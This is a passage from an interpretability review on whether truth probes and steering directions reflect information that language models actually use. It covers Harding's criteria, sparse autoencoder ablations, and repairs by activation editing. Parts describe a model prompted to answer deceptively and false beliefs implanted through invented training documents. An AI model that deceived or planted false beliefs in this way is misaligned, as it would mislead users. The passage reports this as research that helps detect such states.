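Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a much larger comparison, covering 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their three datasets concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They judge a probe by five criteria:

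- Correlation: the probe is accurate on new statements from the dataset that supplied its training examples.
- Generalisation: it is also accurate on the other datasets.
- Selectivity: it does not call a statement true or false when the statement is neither.
- Manipulation: moving an activation along the probe's direction changes the model's output in a predictable way.
- Locality: the change mostly affects words that bear on truth, and leaves unrelated words alone.

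Correlation corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and manipulation corresponds to her use criterion. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad liken locality to her misrepresentation criterion, but locality guards against side effects, so it is closer to her control condition.

To test selectivity, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up statements about things that don't exist, like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned whether this is true. They built a three-way probe, sAwMIL, with a label for "neither", because most truth probes can only label a statement true or false.

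Training first identifies which token activations distinguish true statements from all others. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fits a linear probe to pick them out. The same procedure produces a probe for false statements and one for statements that are neither, and a final step turns the three scores into probabilities. The combined probe abstains when the scores don't clearly favour one label.

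A version trained on word meanings scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The direction for true statements was not simply the reverse of the direction for false ones, which counts against the common assumption that both lie on a single axis.

The causal test uses an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad push the activation at its last token forwards along the probe's direction, then backwards, and record how each push changes the log-probability of "Latvia". They do the same for a random sequence of tokens of equal length. The four changes combine into a difference in differences:

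$$\beta_3 = \left(\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}\right) - \left(\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}}\right).$$

Suppose the forward push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.4. If the figures for the random tokens are 0.2 and 0.1, then $\beta_3$ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A push that affected the correct word and the random tokens equally would give 0.

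Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide $\beta_3$ by the standard deviation of their statistical model's residuals, take the absolute value, and pool the results over all 48 combinations of language model and dataset. At the stronger of two doses, the pooled effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's direction for true statements, 0.411 for TTPD (the probe that Bürger and colleagues built to handle negation), and 0.155 for the mean difference. The effect was statistically significant in 41 combinations for sAwMIL, 40 for TTPD, and 24 for the mean difference.

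This is good evidence that some truth directions affect the correct word in particular, across many models. But because the effect sizes are absolute values, a direction that made the correct word less probable would score as well as one that made it more probable. The random tokens are also a weak comparison. Few of them would make sense after "The city of Riga is in", so a direction that raised the probability of country names in general would score well too. "Estonia" would have been a better comparison for "Latvia".

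The timing of the push makes it harder to tell what the test measures. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value yet, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves criticise probes that assign one to such fragments. An activation at that point can hardly carry information about the truth of a statement the model has not finished reading. The push may instead change how strongly the model favours what it has learned about Riga. That would be worth knowing, but it would not show that the model uses the truth value of a complete statement.

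### Effective but inaccurate

TTPD had almost as large an effect as sAwMIL, but it was much worse at classifying statements, especially those from datasets it was not trained on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the direction TTPD found affects the output but is mixed with noise.

A probe can misclassify statements on some topics even though pushing activations along its direction changes the model's output on those topics. This is possible because the probe's score adds up everything that varies along its direction, whereas a push changes the output only through the parts that later layers respond to. Suppose a probe computes $t + 2n$, where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and classifies a statement as true when the score is positive. Later layers respond to $t$ but not to $n$. In statements about cities, $n$ is always 0, so the probe classifies every statement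 correctly. In statements about medicines, $n$ is always 1, so true statements score 3, false ones score 1, and the probe classifies them all as true. Pushing an activation along the probe's direction still raises $t$ for both topics, and so changes the output.

Part of TTPD's low accuracy also comes from how the researchers scored it. Its training examples were all true or false, so they added a rule that labels a statement "neither" when its score doesn't clearly fit either group. TTPD might have generalised better if it had only needed to separate true statements from false ones.

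### Taking one direction apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single probe in detail. They took TTPD's truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active for any one input. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

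$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i),$$

where $w$ is the probe's weights. The dictionary had 16,384 features. The model's task was to say whether a statement was true or false, with an instruction to answer deceptively.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features first by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe, and then by a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature's activity would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This overlap is small but above chance, which would put fewer than one feature in both top 100s.

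They then subtracted groups of features from the activation and let the remaining layers run. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and random features about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not garbled its output. The gap between features on both lists and probe-only features was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features on both lists then flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

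Despite the 12% overlap, what the probe detects does affect the model's output, but the size of the probe's weights is a poor guide to which parts are responsible. The first ranking leaves out $f_i$, so a feature that is almost never active can rank near the top while adding nothing to the probe's score. When the researchers instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1%.

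The flips are harder to interpret because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 test statements. Removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the features supply evidence for "True". But 90 flips spread evenly over the model's original answers would have split about 80 to 10, which is not very different from 86 to 4.

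Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0% after the edit, so the edit did not restore honesty. The use test requires the edit to make the output worse, and whether it did depends on how success is measured. Performance got worse if success means giving the correct answer. But the prompt asked the model to deceive, and the model did that better after the edit, giving the wrong answer 67.0% of the time instead of 59.7%. The same edit therefore supports a verdict of "used" for one task but not for the other.

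The edit also wasn't a clean ablation, because subtracting an active feature sets its contribution to zero, which later layers may treat as evidence for "False" rather than as no evidence. LEACE avoids this by giving true and false statements the same average representation. The flip rate reached 31% with 96 shared features removed but fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

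The main results also come from one model and one layer. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a second probe, for code written to cheat its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score, and they could not draw conclusions from that result.

### Why the best probe steers badly

In the early experiments, the mean difference usually steered better than a trained probe's weights did. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the two should come apart. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference, and let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the activations within each group, which describes how much they vary among statements with the same label. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the direction that separates them best is

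$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

For example, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers, each 2 higher on average for true statements than for false ones. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. The mean difference is $(2, 2)$, but the best separating direction is $(2/1,\ 2/16) = (2,\ 0.125)$, which gives the second number little weight because it is noisy. Along this direction, the two groups are 2.06 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.97 along the mean difference.

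Steering depends much more on what the later layers respond to than on the noise. If they respond to the sum of the two numbers, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that sum by 1.41. The same push along the best separating direction changes it by only 1.06, because it hardly changes the second number. With thousands of dimensions, the gap can be far greater.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between these two:

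$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the direction adjusts strongly for noise, and as $\lambda$ grows it turns towards the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They matched the side effects of every direction, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the best false one. They also ran the experiment on positive and negative Yelp reviews.

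The best probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, and all of them adjusted a good deal for noise. The mean difference was a much weaker probe, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89. But a direction near the best probe was only 21% to 64% as effective as the mean difference at steering truthfulness.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers for both properties in all three models. In 59 of the 60 settings, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where steering along the mean difference did not work. In 55 of the 59, the two ranges didn't overlap.

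If steering along a probe's weights has little effect, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the probe may have found the right information along a direction that is poorly suited to changing it.

This result seems to conflict with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's finding that the mean difference had the smallest effect of the directions they tried. But they scaled each push by the spread of that probe's scores, so different probes could disturb the model by different amounts. They also pushed before the statement was complete. Neither study alone supports a firm ranking, but Sadeghi and Becker's is the fairer comparison because it matched the directions' side effects. Its main weakness is that its truthfulness directions and test questions both came from TruthfulQA.

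### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried to make the same models answer "I don't know". They asked the models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, such as who directed a certain film, and told them that they could give that answer. For each question, each model gave one main answer and five randomly sampled ones. They called a wrong main answer a confident error if all five samples were also wrong and at least four repeated it, and an uncertain error if at most two repeated it.

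The steering direction was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model declined to answer.

| Questions and direction | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
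| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The direction clearly has its own effect, since a random direction with the same side effect had a much smaller one. Steering with it looks useful for reducing false answers, though it also slightly reduces correct ones. It did not help the models find the right answer. Among errors where at least one sample had been correct, steering corrected 11% in LLaMA and 3% in the other two models, while a random direction corrected between 6% and 9%.

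If later layers used this direction as information about whether the model can answer the question, steering should have made the models decline on confident errors too, because they had no correct answer to those questions either. The results look more like a general push towards "I don't know" that succeeds when the competing answer is weak. Stronger pushes along a random direction also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones.

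The way Sadeghi and Becker found the direction supports this reading. Without steering, the models declined to answer between 57% and 78% of the questions, so refusals made up most of the group with no correct answer. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the mean difference mainly separated questions a model was about to decline from questions it was about to answer correctly.

### Used as information about what?

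Studies have fairly well established that later layers respond to truth directions. Steering along these directions has a larger effect than steering along random ones, and the effect on the correct word appears in most of the 48 combinations that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested. Removing one such direction flips almost a fifth of a model's answers. Truth probes therefore come close to passing the use test on some tasks, but it is still unclear whether the model uses what they detect as information about truth.

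An effect on one task can't show that a direction represents truth, because a direction that represents something else could have the same effect. For example, a direction that only made the word "TRUE" more likely would change a model's answers in a true-or-false quiz. Marks and Tegmark's directions avoid the simplest version of this problem, since they came from statements with no question attached. But Marks and Tegmark tested them on only one kind of question, and a direction for likely text also worked on it.

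Applying the same edit in several tasks that call for different outputs would provide better evidence. Suppose a researcher shifts the activation for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" towards true. The model should then become more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the statement is true, and "no" when asked whether it is false. An edit that merely favoured "yes" would fail on the second question. When the model continues a dialogue, the next speaker should be less likely to correct the claim. The model's count of the words in the sentence should stay the same.

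No experiment has yet shown a pattern like this, and some results suggest otherwise. Jayabahu's steering may only have favoured one value of the secret bit, and Yu and colleagues' vector strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred.

There is some reason to expect that models use truth for more than answering questions about it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then, more slowly, learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Experiments with pretrained language models fit this account.

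In such text, whether one statement is true helps predict whether the next one will be. If large models use truth this way, shifting a true statement's activation towards false should make them assign higher probability to falsehoods later in the same text, even when the prompt contains no question about what is true.

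## Testing for misrepresentation by correcting a feature

If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", it may have encoded "waltzes" as a verb, but other faults would produce the same output. To help tell these faults apart, a researcher using Harding's third test corrects the activation and checks whether the output improves.

### Four explanations for one wrong answer

| What went wrong | What probes find | What a correction should do |
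|---|---|---|
| BERT does not represent parts of speech | Across the task, probes do no better than guessing | There is nothing to correct |
| BERT misrepresents "waltzes" | Probes work in general but read this word as a verb | BERT finds the sentence more acceptable |
| BERT encodes "waltzes" correctly, but later layers misuse the information | Probes read the word as a noun | Little or nothing |
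| The probe is mistaken | The probe reads a verb, but later layers treat the word as a noun | The probe's reading changes and BERT's answer doesn't |

Wrong answers are often poor evidence of misrepresentation. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examined errors by models that answer questions about pictures. If a cup is to the left of a plate and a model has encoded the two positions the wrong way round, it should answer that the cup is on the right and that the plate is on the left. But for between 64% and 93% of left-right and up-down errors, the answer stayed the same when the question swapped the two objects. On one benchmark, 64.3% of the wrong answers matched the answer the model gave when shown a blank image. Many of these errors probably had little to do with how the model encoded the positions.

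A network can also contain the right information and still answer wrongly. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state, on restoring missing suffixes in Basque. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even when the network produced a wrong one. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of the answers themselves.

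### The modify condition and the correct intervention

Harding again defines the edit by its effect on $\mathcal{G}_{Z,S_{Dec}}$, the set of probes that are plausible proxies for the later layers. Let $q$ be a target distribution over the labels. An edit $a$ satisfies the modify condition if, for every successful probe $g$ in the set,

$$D_{KL}\left(q \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\right) < D_{KL}\left(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\right).$$

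The edit must move every plausible probe's prediction closer to the target. If it also meets the control condition, meaning it leaves other properties roughly unchanged, it is a modify intervention. A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the true label distribution $p_Z(s)$.

"Waltzes" is a noun here, so the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1, and the divergence is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". If an edit raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.7, the divergence falls from 2.32 to 0.51 bits. But if the same edit lowers the probability that another plausible probe gives to "noun" from 0.40 to 0.35, that probe's divergence rises from 1.32 to 1.51 bits, and the edit fails the condition.

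According to Harding, $h(s)$ misrepresents $Z$ if and only if a correct intervention improves the output "in an expected way". BERT should rate the sentence as more acceptable after the edit, because "danced" can take a noun as its object. If the edit made BERT rate scrambled sentences as acceptable too, the improvement would be unrelated to parts of speech.

This definition also covers activations that most people would call weak rather than wrong. Suppose the probes already give "noun" a probability of 0.7, and an edit raises it to 0.9. The divergence falls from 0.51 to 0.15 bits, so if BERT's answer improves, the original activation counts as a misrepresentation. This fits Harding's informal account, on which an activation misrepresents a property when later layers interpret it as giving any label distribution other than the true one. But a misrepresentation in this sense doesn't support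 the claim that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb, which requires the probes to have favoured "verb" before the edit.

The test looks for an actual misrepresentation, so it is narrower than the criterion, which requires only that one be possible. A network that never made a mistake about parts of speech could still meet the criterion.

### Why a patch is not a correction

A simpler experiment would patch in an activation from a sentence that BERT accepts, such as "John danced tangos across the room". "Tangos" and the word it replaces are both plural nouns for dances, and the sentences are otherwise identical.

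But BERT may have encoded "tangos" as a verb in the second sentence too, and accepted that sentence for some other reason. The patch would then replace one misrepresentation with another. If BERT still rejected the original sentence, the researcher might wrongly conclude that parts of speech had nothing to do with the error. To use the patch as a correction, the researcher must already know that the second activation is accurate, which is the kind of fact the test is meant to establish.

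A successful patch would also be ambiguous, because the two activations may differ in ways that aren't apparent from the sentences. Harding notes that people want to explain neural networks partly because the networks sometimes treat inputs differently when people can see no relevant difference. A patch shows what would have happened with the activation from another input, but the test requires knowing what would have happened if the activation had encoded this input correctly.

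Gradient edits are closer to corrections because they start from the input's own activation and true label. But they usually rely on a single probe and can disturb other properties.

### Correcting the number of a noun

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tried an edit of this kind on a two-layer LSTM in *Under the Hood*, five years before Harding published the test. The network's task was to predict the correct verb form, such as "suggests" rather than "suggest" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The task is harder when an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's, comes between the subject and the verb.

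They trained probes to predict from the network's state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In the second layer's memory cell, the probes were 91% accurate on sentences where the network gave the correct form a higher probability, and 65% accurate where it gave the wrong form a higher probability.

Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each word position, using sentences whose attractor came three words after the subject. In sentences that the network got wrong, the probes' accuracy was already lower at the subject, and it fell below chance after the attractor. The researchers concluded that the states no longer contained any information about number. But a probe that gives the wrong number more often than the right one is still picking up some information. The state may now encode the attractor's number, which would be a misrepresentation rather than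 a lack of information.

To make the correction, they paused the network just after the subject and used a gradient edit to move the probes' predictions slightly towards the correct grammatical number. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

| Sentences | Right verb preferred, no edit | Right verb preferred, with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

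The gains are less impressive as counts. There were 41 original sentences, each with nine variants in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. After the edit, the model got three more of the 41 original sentences right and 18 more of the 369 variants. About two thirds of the errors on the original sentences remained, as did five sixths of those on the variants.

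Some details suggest that the edit changed the information about number that the network carried forward. Probes were also more accurate at later words, including probes on parts of the network that the researchers had not edited directly. Predictions for other words hardly changed. In the example above, the score for "suggests" went from −5.75 to −5.69, while the score for "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, so "suggests" now scored higher.

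But Giulianelli and colleagues didn't try random edits or edits towards the wrong number, so it is unclear how many of the 21 extra sentences they could have gained by disturbing the state in some other way. They also edited every sentence, whether or not the probes had misread it, so some of the gains may have come from strengthening a number that the network had encoded correctly but too weakly.

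### Correcting a parse

A correction can fail because the network stores the same information twice. Suppose an activation contains two copies of a sentence's grammatical structure, and a probe uses one while the later layers use the other. A gradient edit based on the probe changes only the probe's copy, so the output stays the same. The researcher might then blame the later layers or the probe, even though the activation did misrepresent the structure.

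In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found that BERT stores grammatical information redundantly. They estimated how much its activations reveal about each word's depth in the sentence's parse tree, the diagram of how words group into phrases. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, the first half of each activation carried 2.7 nats of this information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half carried 2.8. The whole activation also carried 2.8, so the two halves must contain much the same information.

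To fix this, they hide a random selection of the activation's numbers from the probe at each training step. The probe can't depend on a single copy of the information, because that copy may be hidden at the next step. Harding suggests that one of these "dropout probes" could approximate the whole set of plausible probes.

Tucker and colleagues first used the probes on ambiguous prompts such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" They edited the activations towards one parse or the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. Earlier work had found no such effect in question-answering models. Dropout probes produced a clear effect, though it was smaller for some kinds of ambiguity than for others.

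Tucker and colleagues then wrote 288 prompts with only one right parse. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. They edited the fourth layer's activations towards the right parse, and the model's answers improved. Probes with more dropout usually helped more, but the highest dropout rates did worse with the strongest edits.

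This comes close to Harding's test. The property is less directly tied to the answer than in the LSTM experiment, because a parse doesn't name the green object and the model still has to use it to find the answer. But better answers don't prove that the original activations encoded the wrong parse, since the edit may have strengthened a correct but weakly encoded one.

Tucker and colleagues made the same correction in a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The model wrongly accepted that "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". It accepted every such inference and was right half the time. Supplying the right parse didn't significantly change its accuracy. In a separate experiment, edits towards different parses never shifted its predictions by more than 1%. The later layers most likely don't use grammatical structure, in which case a wrong parse can't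 have caused the errors.

### Repairs in recent models

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) looked for errors that a model makes even though it has encoded the right answer. Each prompt contained eight nouns, each paired with an action word, then 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so a model couldn't answer from memory.

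The study covered 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Two made too few errors to analyse. In the other 14, a linear probe on the residual stream predicted the right action word on about 32% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight action words. In the models where the probe worked best, its prediction usually changed to match when the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different noun, so it wasn't simply detecting which words were in the prompt.

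They then tried to repair errors in eight models, using six pairs and a longer distraction. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they steered the activation from the average for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's. This raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average. They also tried steering by the same amount in a random direction, and steering towards the true answer. The table shows the share of errors that each edit repaired in four of the models.

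| Model | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction | Towards the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The last column shows the closest thing to a correct intervention, which repaired almost every error in two of these models. Taken literally, Harding's test therefore implies that the activations had misrepresented the pairing, even on trials where the probe had already decoded the right word. It seems more natural to say that on those trials the right word was present but too weak to determine the output.

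A more basic problem with treating these repairs as corrections is that the label the researchers edited was also the word the model had to produce, so they may simply have pushed the model towards that word. Adding the direction for the right word in the last block repaired at least 99% of errors in every model, and this would work whatever had caused the error. In the waltzes example, by contrast, the edit concerns a part of speech and the output is a judgement about grammar, so BERT has to use the corrected information to make that judgement.

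Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2026, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which steering failed to correct errors that probes had detected. Their own success may depend on the artificial task or on choosing a separate target for each trial.

A repair can work even without information about the right answer. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect an object's place in a row or column from a model's encoding of an image. They added the probes' directions to every part of the encoding, without using labels for the objects' positions. On photographs, this corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors about the relative positions of objects and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Adding random directions corrected 10% and 13%.

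Cui and colleagues chose the strength of the edit separately for each question, which inflates these figures, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose it on one set of images and tested it on another. Since the edit contained nothing about where the objects were, the models must already have had some information about their locations. Weak or badly used information therefore explains the repaired errors better than a wrong encoding does. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), strengthening a single feature associated with multiplication fixed a wrong step in an arithmetic problem. That signal also seems to have been too weak, though this is only one case.

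Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) give the closest example of a systematic error with an identified cause in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. They studied how Qwen2-VL-7B tracks which colour goes with which shape. The model first locates the relevant object using an internal index, which they call a position ID, and then uses the index to look up the object's features.

In one experiment, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position IDs of two objects and asked the model for the colour of one of them. In the layers that look up features, the swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model give the other object's colour. They then studied errors the model makes by itself, which are more common when the objects in a picture share features. They traced these errors to failures in the same mechanism and improved the model's performance by intervening on its outputs. They could therefore both cause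 and repair the same kind of mistake, which is much better evidence than a repair alone.

### Controls for a convincing repair

Even a perfect correction of "waltzes" would be a single changed answer. To show that BERT had misrepresented the word, a researcher would need at least four controls:

- Random edits of the same size. On a yes-or-no question, an edit that scrambled the activation enough to make BERT guess would fix about half of its errors.
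- Edits towards a wrong label. BERT accepts "John sang ballads across the room", say. Editing "ballads" towards "verb" should make it less acceptable. If edits towards "noun" and towards "verb" both make BERT more likely to accept a sentence, they are affecting something else.
- Cases that BERT already gets right. These must include ungrammatical sentences, because an edit that simply favours "grammatical" would fix every wrong rejection. The correction should leave BERT's verdict on "John danced waltzes the across room" unchanged.
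- A predicted pattern of errors. If BERT confuses nouns with verbs, its wrong rejections should be concentrated among words that can be either, like "waltzes", and be rarer for words like "ballads".

The pattern of a model's errors can support an explanation of them before anyone edits an activation. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) proposes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B confuses objects because their representations partly overlap. If the model uses the same code for "red" in every red object, it should have the most trouble finding a red square when red circles and blue squares are nearby. A model with a separate code for each combination of colour and shape should not have this difficulty.

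Of the experiments above, *Legible Failures* has the clearest comparison with random edits. It also tested edits on answers that were already correct. Steering towards the probe's label preserved between 64% and 97% of them, depending on the model. The true-label edit was guaranteed to preserve all of them, because when the model's answer is already right, the edit's starting point and target are the same and it changes nothing.

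### A good map in the wrong hands

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) accepts conditions on information and use that are close to Harding's, but argues that misrepresentation is not a test of whether something is a representation.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. A driver who lines it up with a compass will reliably reach the right place, while one who always lines it up the wrong way round will reliably get lost. The map is the same in both cases, so it would be strange to say that only the successful driver has one. A driver who keeps to the highways will also do as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect one. Yetman concludes that neither accuracy nor error explains success or failure without an account of how the system uses the representation.

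The objection counts against the first version of Harding's paper (June 2023), which held that when a model fails on an input, "it is precisely misrepresentation which explains its failure". The lost driver is a counterexample because the driver fails even though the map is accurate.

The later version makes a weaker claim. Harding now describes misrepresentation as one source of failure among others. A representation is incorrect, roughly, if later layers that treat it in their usual way process the input as though it had a label that it lacks. This usually makes the output worse, but not always. Something may have gone wrong in producing the activation, or the input may be unlike those for which the system's usual way of working succeeds. (Philosophers disagree about whether an unfamiliar environment can produce a misrepresentation.)

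This answer works well for a driver who holds the map the wrong way round once. The usual way of reading the map leads to the right place, so the map is accurate and the driver has misused it. The answer works less well for a driver who always holds the map the wrong way round, because that is then the usual way of reading it, and the map would count as inaccurate.

Harding's formal tests give a different result for such a system. Suppose an activation contains a number that is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the later layers always treat 1 as a verb and −1 as a noun. A successful probe reads the number correctly. Pushing the number further in the right direction does not improve the output, so the test finds no misrepresentation, which seems right. But removing the information improves the output from always wrong to right about half the time, so the information also fails the use test.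 Yetman's point about reliable failure is therefore at least as much a problem for Harding's second criterion as for the third.

Harding could reply that the tests are always relative to a task. If success meant giving the wrong answer, the same information would pass the use test. Yetman anticipates this reply and thinks it gives up too much explanatory power, because a representation that exists only relative to one task explains less than a map does. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any two other points in the city.

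The highway map is an easier case. The part of the map that shows side streets makes no difference to driving on highways, so it fails the use test for that task. The part that shows highways is accurate. Harding can assess the two parts separately, and the misrepresentation criterion requires only that the map could have been wrong about the highways.

The example shows a problem with the words "if and only if" in the formal test. BERT might encode "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence that is ungrammatical for some other reason. Correcting that encoding wouldn't improve BERT's verdict, which is already right, even though the encoding was incorrect. Harding's later wording, unlike the formal definition, allows for harmless errors like this. It is safer to treat an improvement as evidence of misrepresentation, and a lack of improvement as evidence against it only where the error should have affected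 the output.

Yetman adds in a footnote that knowledge is a representational state that can't be mistaken, since nobody can know something false. This threatens Harding's criteria less, because they apply to parts of a system and not to what a whole person or model knows. The brain state behind a piece of knowledge could presumably have occurred when the belief was false, though the belief would then not have counted as knowledge.

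## Do truth probes pass the misrepresentation test?

The labels for truth probes follow the facts, not what the model has learned. When a probe classifies a false statement as true, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model encoded the statement wrongly or the probe misclassified a correct encoding. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but we don't know how a given model classifies it, and a model whose training data didn't mention Bissau may not classify it as either true or false. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be weak.

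Harding's test therefore requires comparing the facts, the probe's reading and the model's behaviour. The table covers false statements, but it also applies to true ones if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout.

| Statement | Probe reads it as | Model treats it as | Effect of correcting the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | Model stops treating it as true | **Misrepresentation** |
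| False | True | True | None | Probe is wrong, or later layers use something else |
| False | True | False | Output was already right | Probe is wrong |
| False | False | True | Little or none | Right information, wrong output |
| False | False | False | Nothing to correct | No error |

To find cases for the first row, researchers need false statements that a model accepts, but studies of truth probes often discard these. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, sampled five answers to each question from a model's default assistant persona and dropped the question if the answers disagreed with the facts. That suited their study of role-play, but a test for misrepresentation needs the questions they dropped.

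### Implanted false facts

One solution is to give a model a false belief on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* by training Llama 3.3 70B on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as true. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents for each. The claims ranged from plausible, such as a 2022 vote in Kansas having the opposite result, to absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

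The models used these facts in tasks that involved them only indirectly. For example, if the implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the task might be to write code for a smart oven. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, although the absurd ones were less robust.

Slocum and colleagues then trained linear probes on layer 35 of the edited models, using 200 true and false statements on unrelated topics, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant. They applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact and counted how often a probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false. The probes did so most of the time for all but the most absurd facts.

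The readings therefore followed what the model had learned, even when it was false. This is good evidence that a truth probe's "mistake" can reflect something about the model. However, the same reversal occurred when the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and only added a persuasive description of the false fact to the prompt. Prompted models gave up the false facts much more easily than trained models when challenged. When the prompt also warned the model that it had learned something false, the probe's reading fell more for prompted facts than for trained-in ones. The reading seems to track what the model is assuming at that moment, which may not be a lasting belief.

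The original model, which has no implanted facts, is an essential control. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the questions as ordinary chat, their probes often classified the false answers as true even in this model. Those readings probably belong in the third row of the table.

In a stricter experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on 59 subjects at a time, including subjects with implanted false facts, and tested each probe on the subject left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only some of the most plausible ones: all five about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

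This is a problem for Harding's test, which considers every plausible probe. If one successful probe classifies the cake temperature as true and another classifies it as false, the test needs a way to tell which is closer to what the later layers do. An analysis of the stricter kind of probe suggests that it partly detected how normal or surprising a claim was. The invented documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected traces of the training method. An edit could help decide between the two probes, because only the one that resembles the later layers should predict how the edit changes the model's answers.

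### The same answer with different readings

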